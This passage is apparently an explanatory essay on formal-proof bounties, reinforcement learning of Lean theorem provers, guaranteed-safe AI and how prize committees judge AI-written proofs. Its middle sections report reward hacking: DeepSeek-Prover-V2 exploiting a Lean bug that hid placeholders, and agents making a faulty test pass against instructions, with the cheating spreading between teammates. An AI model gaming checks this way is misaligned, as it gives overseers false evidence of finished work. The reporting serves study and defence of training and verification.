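Cost is another problem. Fomin expected the first customers to be Lean users who would pay a graduate student about ten dollars for a basic lemma. By Bailey's estimate, verifying a certificate on Ethereum would have cost nearly twice that.

An institution could refuse to pay for a valid proof, but this would be hard to hide, because Ada could publish the proof and anyone could run the same checker on it. Publishing it wouldn't get her the money, but an institution that depends on its reputation would have a lot to lose. A dishonest employee could also pass her proof to a friend. Ada can protect herself by posting a hash of the proof, her name and a random number on a public forum before she submits anything. This is the one method in this section that nearly every bounty should use, and it needs no blockchain.

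A blockchain makes more sense when provers or posters are anonymous, or live in countries where they could not realistically sue each other. Even then, the network doesn't have to check every proof. In Kumaresan and Bentov's scheme for paying workers, the client locks up the money, the worker sends the result directly, and both sign an agreement that releases the payment without a check. The worker sends the network a certificate only if the client refuses to sign. A bounty could work the same way once Ada has published her commitment. The poster gains nothing by refusing, because Ada can still prove to the contract that she is owed the money, so most payments should go through without anyone making a certificate.

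## Proof checks as the reward for AI systems

AI developers reward far more proofs than any marketplace does, without paying anyone. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts huge numbers of theorems, a proof checker tests each attempt, and the developers adjust the model so that it succeeds more often. In theorem proving, the reward usually depends only on whether a finished proof passes, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

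### From a checked proof to a better prover

A language model writes a proof piece by piece, choosing each symbol or word according to probabilities. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one common method, a round of training on a single theorem works like this:

1. The model writes several proofs of the theorem. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) used 32.
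2. Lean checks each proof and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each result. If four of the 32 proofs pass, the average is 0.125, so each success scores 0.875 and each failure scores −0.125.
4. The program changes the weights slightly, which makes the choices in the successful proofs more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

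After many theorems, the model also gets better at proving theorems it has never seen. The parts of this process correspond closely to those of a bounty:

| | Bounty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the theorem | The poster | The developer |
| What a valid proof earns | Money | A change that makes similar proofs more likely |
| What sets the rules | The formal statement and the submission checker | The same, plus the formula for the reward |
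| Which valid proofs count | Usually only the first | All of them |
| What a false proof costs | The bounty | A model that may write more false proofs |

Training rewards every valid proof, so there is no race between provers and no front-running. The developer doesn't have to offer enough money to attract provers, but pays for every failed attempt.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is one of the best-documented systems of this kind. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned first from a large collection of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning required many more theorems than people had formalized, so another AI model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal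 statements.

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains, while a search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising ones further. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof with 12 tactics in a row scores −12 and a shorter one scores higher. If the proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts, so two branches of five tactics score higher than branches of three and seven. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem evenly.

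Many of the 80 million statements didn't match the problems they came from. This did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them. The system randomly chose which of the two it should attempt. This training may also be good practice for exposing misstated theorems, which AlphaProof now does for *Formal Conjectures*.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues then tested AlphaProof on problems they had kept out of the training:

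| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, except geometry | PutnamBench (test problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training for each problem | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Going from the first row to the last takes 360,000 times as much computing and doubles the number of Putnam problems solved. At the 2024 Olympiad, an earlier version solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training on each. The three included one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

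Newer systems have far surpassed these results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two provers solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. One of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, combines the general coding agent Claude Code with tools for working with Lean, so a strong prover no longer needs a model built only for proofs.

### When every attempt fails

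A model trained with a reward of 1 or 0 learns nothing from a theorem it never proves, because an attempt that fails at the last step gets the same 0 as one that fails at the first. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes about one proof in a thousand, and a batch of 32 attempts has only a 3 percent chance of containing a success. In the other 97 percent of batches, every reward is 0, the same as the batch average, so the weights don't change.

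AlphaProof's extra training deals with this by supplying easier theorems. A language model writes variants of the hard problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trains on those until it can prove the original. The variants resemble bounties on lemmas, except that the final proof doesn't have to use them. Lean still checks every proof, so the reward is as reliable as before, but the method takes a lot of computing.

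Other developers give rewards for part of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual tactics according to where Lean reports the first error. The paper explains this by giving each unfinished proof a value, the chance that it will lead to a complete one. Suppose this value rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4 as the model adds two good tactics, and drops to 0 when the third causes an error. If each tactic's reward is the change in value, the three tactics receive 0.1, 0.2 and −0.4. The total is −0.1 for every failed proof of this theorem, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy tactics, but the training program can still penalize the third tactic and reward the first two.

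In practice nobody knows these values, and Lean's error messages are an imperfect substitute. For example, a model trying to prove that 7 or 8 is prime may choose to prove that 8 is prime. Lean accepts this step without an error, even though the proof can no longer succeed. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried comparing the number of unproved goals before and after each tactic. That measure could mislead too, since a model might create trivial goals just to close them. The same paper tested a pass-or-fail reward by itself, which raised one model's score on miniF2F from 63.1 to 68.4 percent. Sparse rewards like this can therefore work well when the model already proves many of the theorems.

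### Can an AI model grade a proof?

A developer could also train or prompt another AI model to judge how good a failed proof is. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do at a simpler task, telling a valid Lean proof from an invalid one. The benchmark has 250 pairs of proofs of olympiad-level problems, 50 for each of five kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the errors. For four of the kinds, Lean confirmed that the valid proof passed and the invalid one failed. The fifth kind replaced the Lean code with Python, which Lean can't read.

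When the graders scored each proof separately, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, giving the valid proof the higher score in 70.1 percent of pairs. In another test, the graders saw both proofs together and had to choose the valid one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude again did best, with 59.8 percent. A grader that guessed at random each time would get 25 percent. These are the results of that test for three graders:

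| Error in the invalid proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B, trained to compare answers | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, trained to write proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46% | 28% | 8% |
| Comments that defend a wrong proof | 52% | 34% | 28% |
| Python instead of Lean | 72% | 100% | 46% |
| Typical mistakes, such as using the wrong assumption | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| Long and sophisticated but wrong | 60% | 2% | 22% |

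Models trained to write proofs were the worst at judging them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the valid proof 95 percent of the time when it came first and 10 percent when it came second, so it mostly chose whichever proof came first. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models learn from correct proofs and get little practice at finding errors.

If a developer used CompassJudger's scores as the reward, training would probably produce long proofs that look impressive but don't work. The developer could cap the reward for a failed proof at 0.2, so that a valid one always gets a higher reward. But on theorems where every attempt fails, the grader's scores would still be the only training signal, and those are the theorems for which developers want a grader.

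Lean can already tell a valid proof from an invalid one, so a grader would be most useful for judging which of two failed proofs came closer. No pair in the benchmark tests this. Claude may also have had an advantage in recognizing errors it had written itself, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are a good reason not to replace Lean with these models, but they don't rule out useful graders for unfinished proofs.

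### Proofs that passed without proving anything

Ulusan and colleagues describe proof checks as rewards "without reward hacking issues". Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In March 2026, de Moura said that AI companies' systems sometimes do this with proof checkers.

The clearest published case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found hidden placeholders in at least three of its proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), DeepSeek reported in its paper that the smaller version of the model had exploited the Lean bug that hid the placeholders.

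Training can teach a model to exploit a bug in the proof checker even if the model doesn't understand the bug or intend to cheat. If one attempt in a million triggers the bug, it earns the same reward as a real proof, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The next million attempts may contain several, each of which reinforces the behavior. The bug can then affect every proof the model writes afterwards, and repairing the checker doesn't remove what the model has learned.

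*Leanabell-Prover* rewarded any proof that compiled and passed verification, even if Lean gave warnings. A `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, normally causes only a warning, so this kind of reward is safe only if a separate check looks for placeholders. AlphaProof's designers were more careful. Their system rejects any tactic that produces a `sorry`, and the kernel checks the finished proof. The search needs a special axiom to set some goals aside temporarily, and the designers restricted access to it to make AlphaProof less likely to use it in proofs.

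Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using up-to-date versions of Lean, checking the axioms, and verifying proofs as strictly as possible during training. Checks as strict as Comparator's are slow, but the developer needs to run them only on proofs that pass a fast check. If 5 percent of attempts pass the fast check, the developer runs Comparator one-twentieth as often and still never rewards a proof that Comparator would reject.

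### Cheating that spreads between agents

A market of AI agents adds another risk, because agents can see what has earned others a reward. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

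Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the programs instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated, because a rejected program can still show other agents how to cheat.

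The cheating partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that saw an empty record both times. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But no agents cheated when these networks moved on to a second problem.

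Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

These numbers don't transfer directly to proof bounties. An honest agent in Vaid's experiments could never pass all the tests, but an honest prover can succeed when a theorem is provable. The closest equivalent is a bounty on a statement that is false by mistake, which anyone could collect only through a flaw in the checker. Agents seeking bounties also can't profit from copying a trick that the checker rejects. Vaid's agents received no money, so the study can't show whether payment would make the cheating worse.

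Whether agents cheat also depends on the model. About 80 percent of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a market can't rely on one developer's models to behave well everywhere.

The danger of publishing a submission as accepted before anyone has checked it thoroughly probably does transfer. The agents in Agent Hunt worked in a shared file, so a trick that earned tokens for one would have been visible to all. A market could keep each accepted proof private until it has passed every kernel and the waiting period has ended. Vaid similarly suggests that a system should accept code only after it has passed hidden tests. A market should also warn agents of a known flaw before any submission that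 exploits it appears as accepted.

### Accepting an AI system's work only with a proof

Proof checks could also protect people from AI systems they don't trust. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose computers that run code only if it comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The specification would be stricter where the risk is greater, and the hardware and operating system would have proofs too. They want to start with critical parts of the most dangerous systems, and especially to protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories from attack by AI.

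This works like a bounty, except that the reward is permission for a program to run, not money. People write the specification, an AI system supplies a program and a proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes. The AI system doesn't have to be honest, but a weak specification would be as dangerous as in a bounty.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described extracting a verified program from a neural network. The network had learned to add numbers, but nobody knew what method it used. An automated tool turned the method into Python code, and his team then used the verifier Dafny to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He called this a toy example. Large AI models do many things that nobody can specify as precisely as addition.

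A specification about events outside the computer also needs a description of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore combine three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's output, a safety specification describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier checks a proof that the output meets the specification in that model. For a power grid, the AI system might propose new settings, and the verifier would accept them only with a proof that the chance of an overload, according to the model, stays below some limit.

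An untrusted AI system might still hide something harmful in its choice among several valid answers. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse. This works better for sorting a list of numbers, which has only one correct result, than for writing a sorting program, since many programs sort correctly.

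### Can anyone specify safety in the physical world?

The main objection, made in Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had been through formal verification, which guaranteed that certain bugs wouldn't make it fail, but not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

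Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that guaranteeing a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is difficult even to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

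Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as its mistakes are on the safe side. An engineer can guarantee that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. To rule out infection by a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins might let it into a human cell, without simulating the whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is safer than missing a dangerous virus. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup if they differ.

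This is a good answer to the demand for perfect simulation, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right specification. Dickson had mentioned that someone could also cause harm by inserting DNA directly into a cell, and a test of whether a virus can enter cells by itself would miss that. A proof can only limit the risk within the model. If the model puts the chance of harm at no more than ε, and the chance that reality departs from the model is δ, the total risk can be as high as

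ε + δ.

Reducing ε from 1 percent to zero achieves little if δ is 10 percent. A monitor helps with δ only if it detects the problem in time for the backup to prevent harm.

Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended. She prefers areas that people understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She also presents it as a way to use AI systems so capable that they could manipulate the people who talk to them. A commenter on her essay asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids exploiting human psychology. The best response is probably to keep such systems away from open conversation and accept only answers with precise specifications, but that would exclude much of the work people want AI to do.

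### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

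ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have built specialized AI models, and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and verification. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had advanced so quickly that building specialized ones no longer made sense. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis she wrote after succeeding Dalrymple as director, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's programme page also reports that developers have made risky AI systems openly available, contrary to one of the programme's original assumptions.

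The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the thing to verify is itself symbolic. Even some critics of the wider proposal support this. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that guarantees about DNA would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, though he didn't regard it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

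ARIA's current call for proposals invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles and must state which attacks they considered and what they assumed. ARIA funds the work itself, so a team doesn't have to finish first to get paid. A separate group of testers then attacks each verified system and may find weaknesses that the proofs don't cover. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

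## What prize committees decide that a checker cannot

Some bounties need hardly any judging, even without a formal proof. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered money for the origin of the "seeds", the numbers behind widely used elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects that protect much internet traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. An NSA employee remembered a joke phrase being used, so people had been searching for one that would produce the seeds.

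In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had worked out in under half an hour how the NIST elliptic curve seeds were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. He didn't need a committee, because he could check the answer by comparing the recomputed numbers with the published ones. But a payout program that accepted only phrases would have rejected the right answer, so it helped to have a person in charge.

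The Millennium Prizes need far more judgement. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems.

### How the Clay Institute awards a prize

Nobody can apply for a Millennium Prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, the institute follows the literature and considers a solution in these stages:

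1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes the solution. The institute can relax its conditions for the publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
2. Mathematicians examine the solution for at least two years.
3. The institute decides whether they generally accept it. Evidence includes articles, conferences and other awards.
4. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.
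5. After the committee reports, the institute decides whether to pay, and whom.

The solution must also answer the questions in the problem's official description, which is written in ordinary mathematical prose. The institute can divide the prize among several solvers and include people whose earlier work was crucial. If it can't determine who deserves credit, it can pay nobody. A counterexample that only forces a rewording of the problem may earn a small prize from other funds, much like a reduced reward for exposing a faulty formal statement.

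### Is it the theorem people wanted?

One of the seven problems concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A solver must prove that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has positive mass. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of the first part.

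A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof and accepted it in November. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

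The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them. A bounty on the original theorem might have paid out for a different theory. Someone posting a bounty on a similar problem could now include tests like the committee's in the formal statement, so experts would not have to make the same judgement again.

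The institute considers only complete solutions, so a proof of the first part earns nothing until somebody also proves the mass gap. A bounty could offer a separate payment for each part.

It is harder to decide whether the Navier–Stokes problem has been solved. OpenAI's September proof, about 230,000 lines of Lean, establishes a breakdown, but only for the case in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official description allows such a force. Scientific American concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but that many experts think of the problem without the force, which OpenAI's method requires. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that the forced version is not the Millennium Problem, and mentions a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

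In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted an AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down without any force. He released about 600,000 lines of Lean but not the numerical part of the proof. An automatic bounty on the official wording would have paid out in September for the forced version, leaving nothing for the unforced version, which interests experts more.

The institute can wait and compare the two proofs. Its rules allow it to decide whether a solution has "satisfactorily answered" the official questions, so it could reject the forced version. But rejecting it would be unfair to a prover who had relied on the published description, and would give provers less reason to trust the next prize. If the institute thinks the description was too generous, it would do better to pay the prize as described and change the descriptions of future problems.

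### Who deserves the credit?

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas in the Navier–Stokes proof belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the institute's rule about earlier work and imagined the prize going to those two, since the institute can't give it to an AI. The rule allows "the inclusion of the author of prior work in the award", which fits a shared prize better than one that excludes the solver. But the institute can interpret and change its own rules.

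Douglas and colleagues found a similar problem with Yang–Mills, where OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. A checker can list the lemmas that a formal proof uses, but it can't detect this kind of omission, because a research programme may supply the strategy for a proof without supplying any Lean code.

Committees can get credit wrong too. The only Millennium Prize so far went to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned down the money and said the decision was unfair to Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on.

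Priority can be just as difficult to decide when two solvers finish together. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but has no minus signs, with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Both come with Lean versions.

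If VP ≠ VNP had carried an automatic bounty and each company had submitted its proof on release, Anthropic would have received everything and OpenAI nothing, although the order of release doesn't show who finished first. If each company had published a hash of its proof when it finished, the bounty could have been paid according to those dates. The hashes still wouldn't show whether the second prover had learned something from the first. A committee could ask for the records of both AI systems, or divide the money if it thought the difference between the dates was too small to matter.

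Erdős's prizes depended on his own judgement and, after his death in 1996, on Ronald Graham's. Graham died in 2020, before the machine-checked refutation of the unit-distance conjecture, for which Erdős had offered $500. Anyone who honours one of these prizes today has to decide for themselves which version of an ambiguous problem it was meant for, and whether a cheque should go to an AI company.

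### Can an AI's owner claim the prize?

Under the institute's rules, "any person" may be eligible except insiders such as board members. An AI system is not a person in law, but a company can be. The rules mention solvers' heirs, which suggests that whoever wrote them had humans in mind. The rules don't specify whether the owner of an AI system counts as a solver.

OpenAI named itself as the author of its Navier–Stokes paper, although the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper acknowledges the work of mathematicians and AI models. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts with no human authors. OpenAI decided not to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but nobody applies for these prizes, and the institute may still want to pay someone.

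The same question has come up for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude. The institute could pay him because he is a person, but Anthropic owns the model and employs him. The institute is struggling to decide who should get the $1 million, according to a BBC report cited in Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026).

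The poster of an automatic bounty doesn't need to answer this question. The bounty sends the money to the address in the winning submission, and the company, its employees and its customers can agree among themselves who keeps it. This is an advantage if the poster only wants a proof, but it works less well for a prize that is also meant to honour someone.

### Does anyone understand the proof?

Alpöge posted the Riemann proof on his website as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, rather than publishing it as an ordinary paper. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to finish it. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans.

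The institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that formal verification was much less developed when it wrote its rules. It still considers the principles behind them valid, and described these as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

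The rules require only general acceptance and don't use the word "understanding". For most of the history of mathematics the difference hardly mattered, because experts accepted a proof after some of them had understood it. Now they could accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true if a kernel had checked a proof, even if no one could explain why it is true. The institute's statement suggests that this kind of acceptance won't be enough for the prize.

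Many mathematicians hold authors to a similar standard. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI company that publishes a proof its staff can't follow breaks this norm even if the proof is correct.

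Whether a prize should require understanding depends on what the sponsor wants. A company that needs to know whether its software is safe needs only a valid proof. The institute set up its prizes partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, so a proof that nobody can read only partly serves its purpose.

The requirement may also affect who wins. If another mathematician turns the 17 million lines into a readable paper and a journal publishes it, the institute could evaluate that paper as the solution and treat Alpöge's proof as earlier work. Several teams wrote out Perelman's terse argument in full, and the institute still gave the prize to him alone. Writing a readable account of the Riemann proof could take much more work than theirs, and people have little reason to do it if the prize doesn't reward it.

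### The case against committees

Committees are slow. Perelman put his proof online in 2002, more than seven years before he won the prize. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its announcement, the institute could not pay before 20 November 2028.

They are also unpredictable. The phrase "sole discretion" appears ten times in the institute's rules. The institute doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. With an automatic bounty, anyone can rerun the checker to see whether the poster should have paid.

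Both problems make a prize less attractive to a prover who works for the money. Suppose a prover already has a valid proof, expects a decision in three years and sees a 70 percent chance of payment. At an annual discount rate of 10 percent, meaning that $1.10 next year is worth $1 now, a $1 million prize is worth about $526,000 to that prover. An automatic bounty of $600,000 would be more attractive, although its sponsor would pay much less.

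A committee can also become the subject of a dispute. The Yang–Mills reviewers kept OpenAI's proof private while they checked it. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that, under pressure from mathematicians, the reviewers had promised to release the Lean version soon, but that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait. The Lean version came out on 10 November. On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is valuable because it lets reviewers publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes, but they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it.

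Their experience supports some delay, since they found both the weak test and the missing credit, but it also suggests that these judgements take weeks rather than years. The institute's two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes in an ordinary proof, and a kernel now does most of that checking. People still have to check what the formal statement means, particularly when an AI system wrote it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. OpenAI's critics can also point to three papers in that release that had no Lean code and have since been retracted because of a sign error.

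A sponsor who cares about credit and understanding could therefore pay in two parts. Of a $1 million prize, $700,000 might go to the prover once the checker accepts the proof and a committee confirms, within 30 days, that it proves the intended theorem. The committee could take two years to divide the other $300,000 among the people whose earlier ideas made the proof possible and those who explain it to others.
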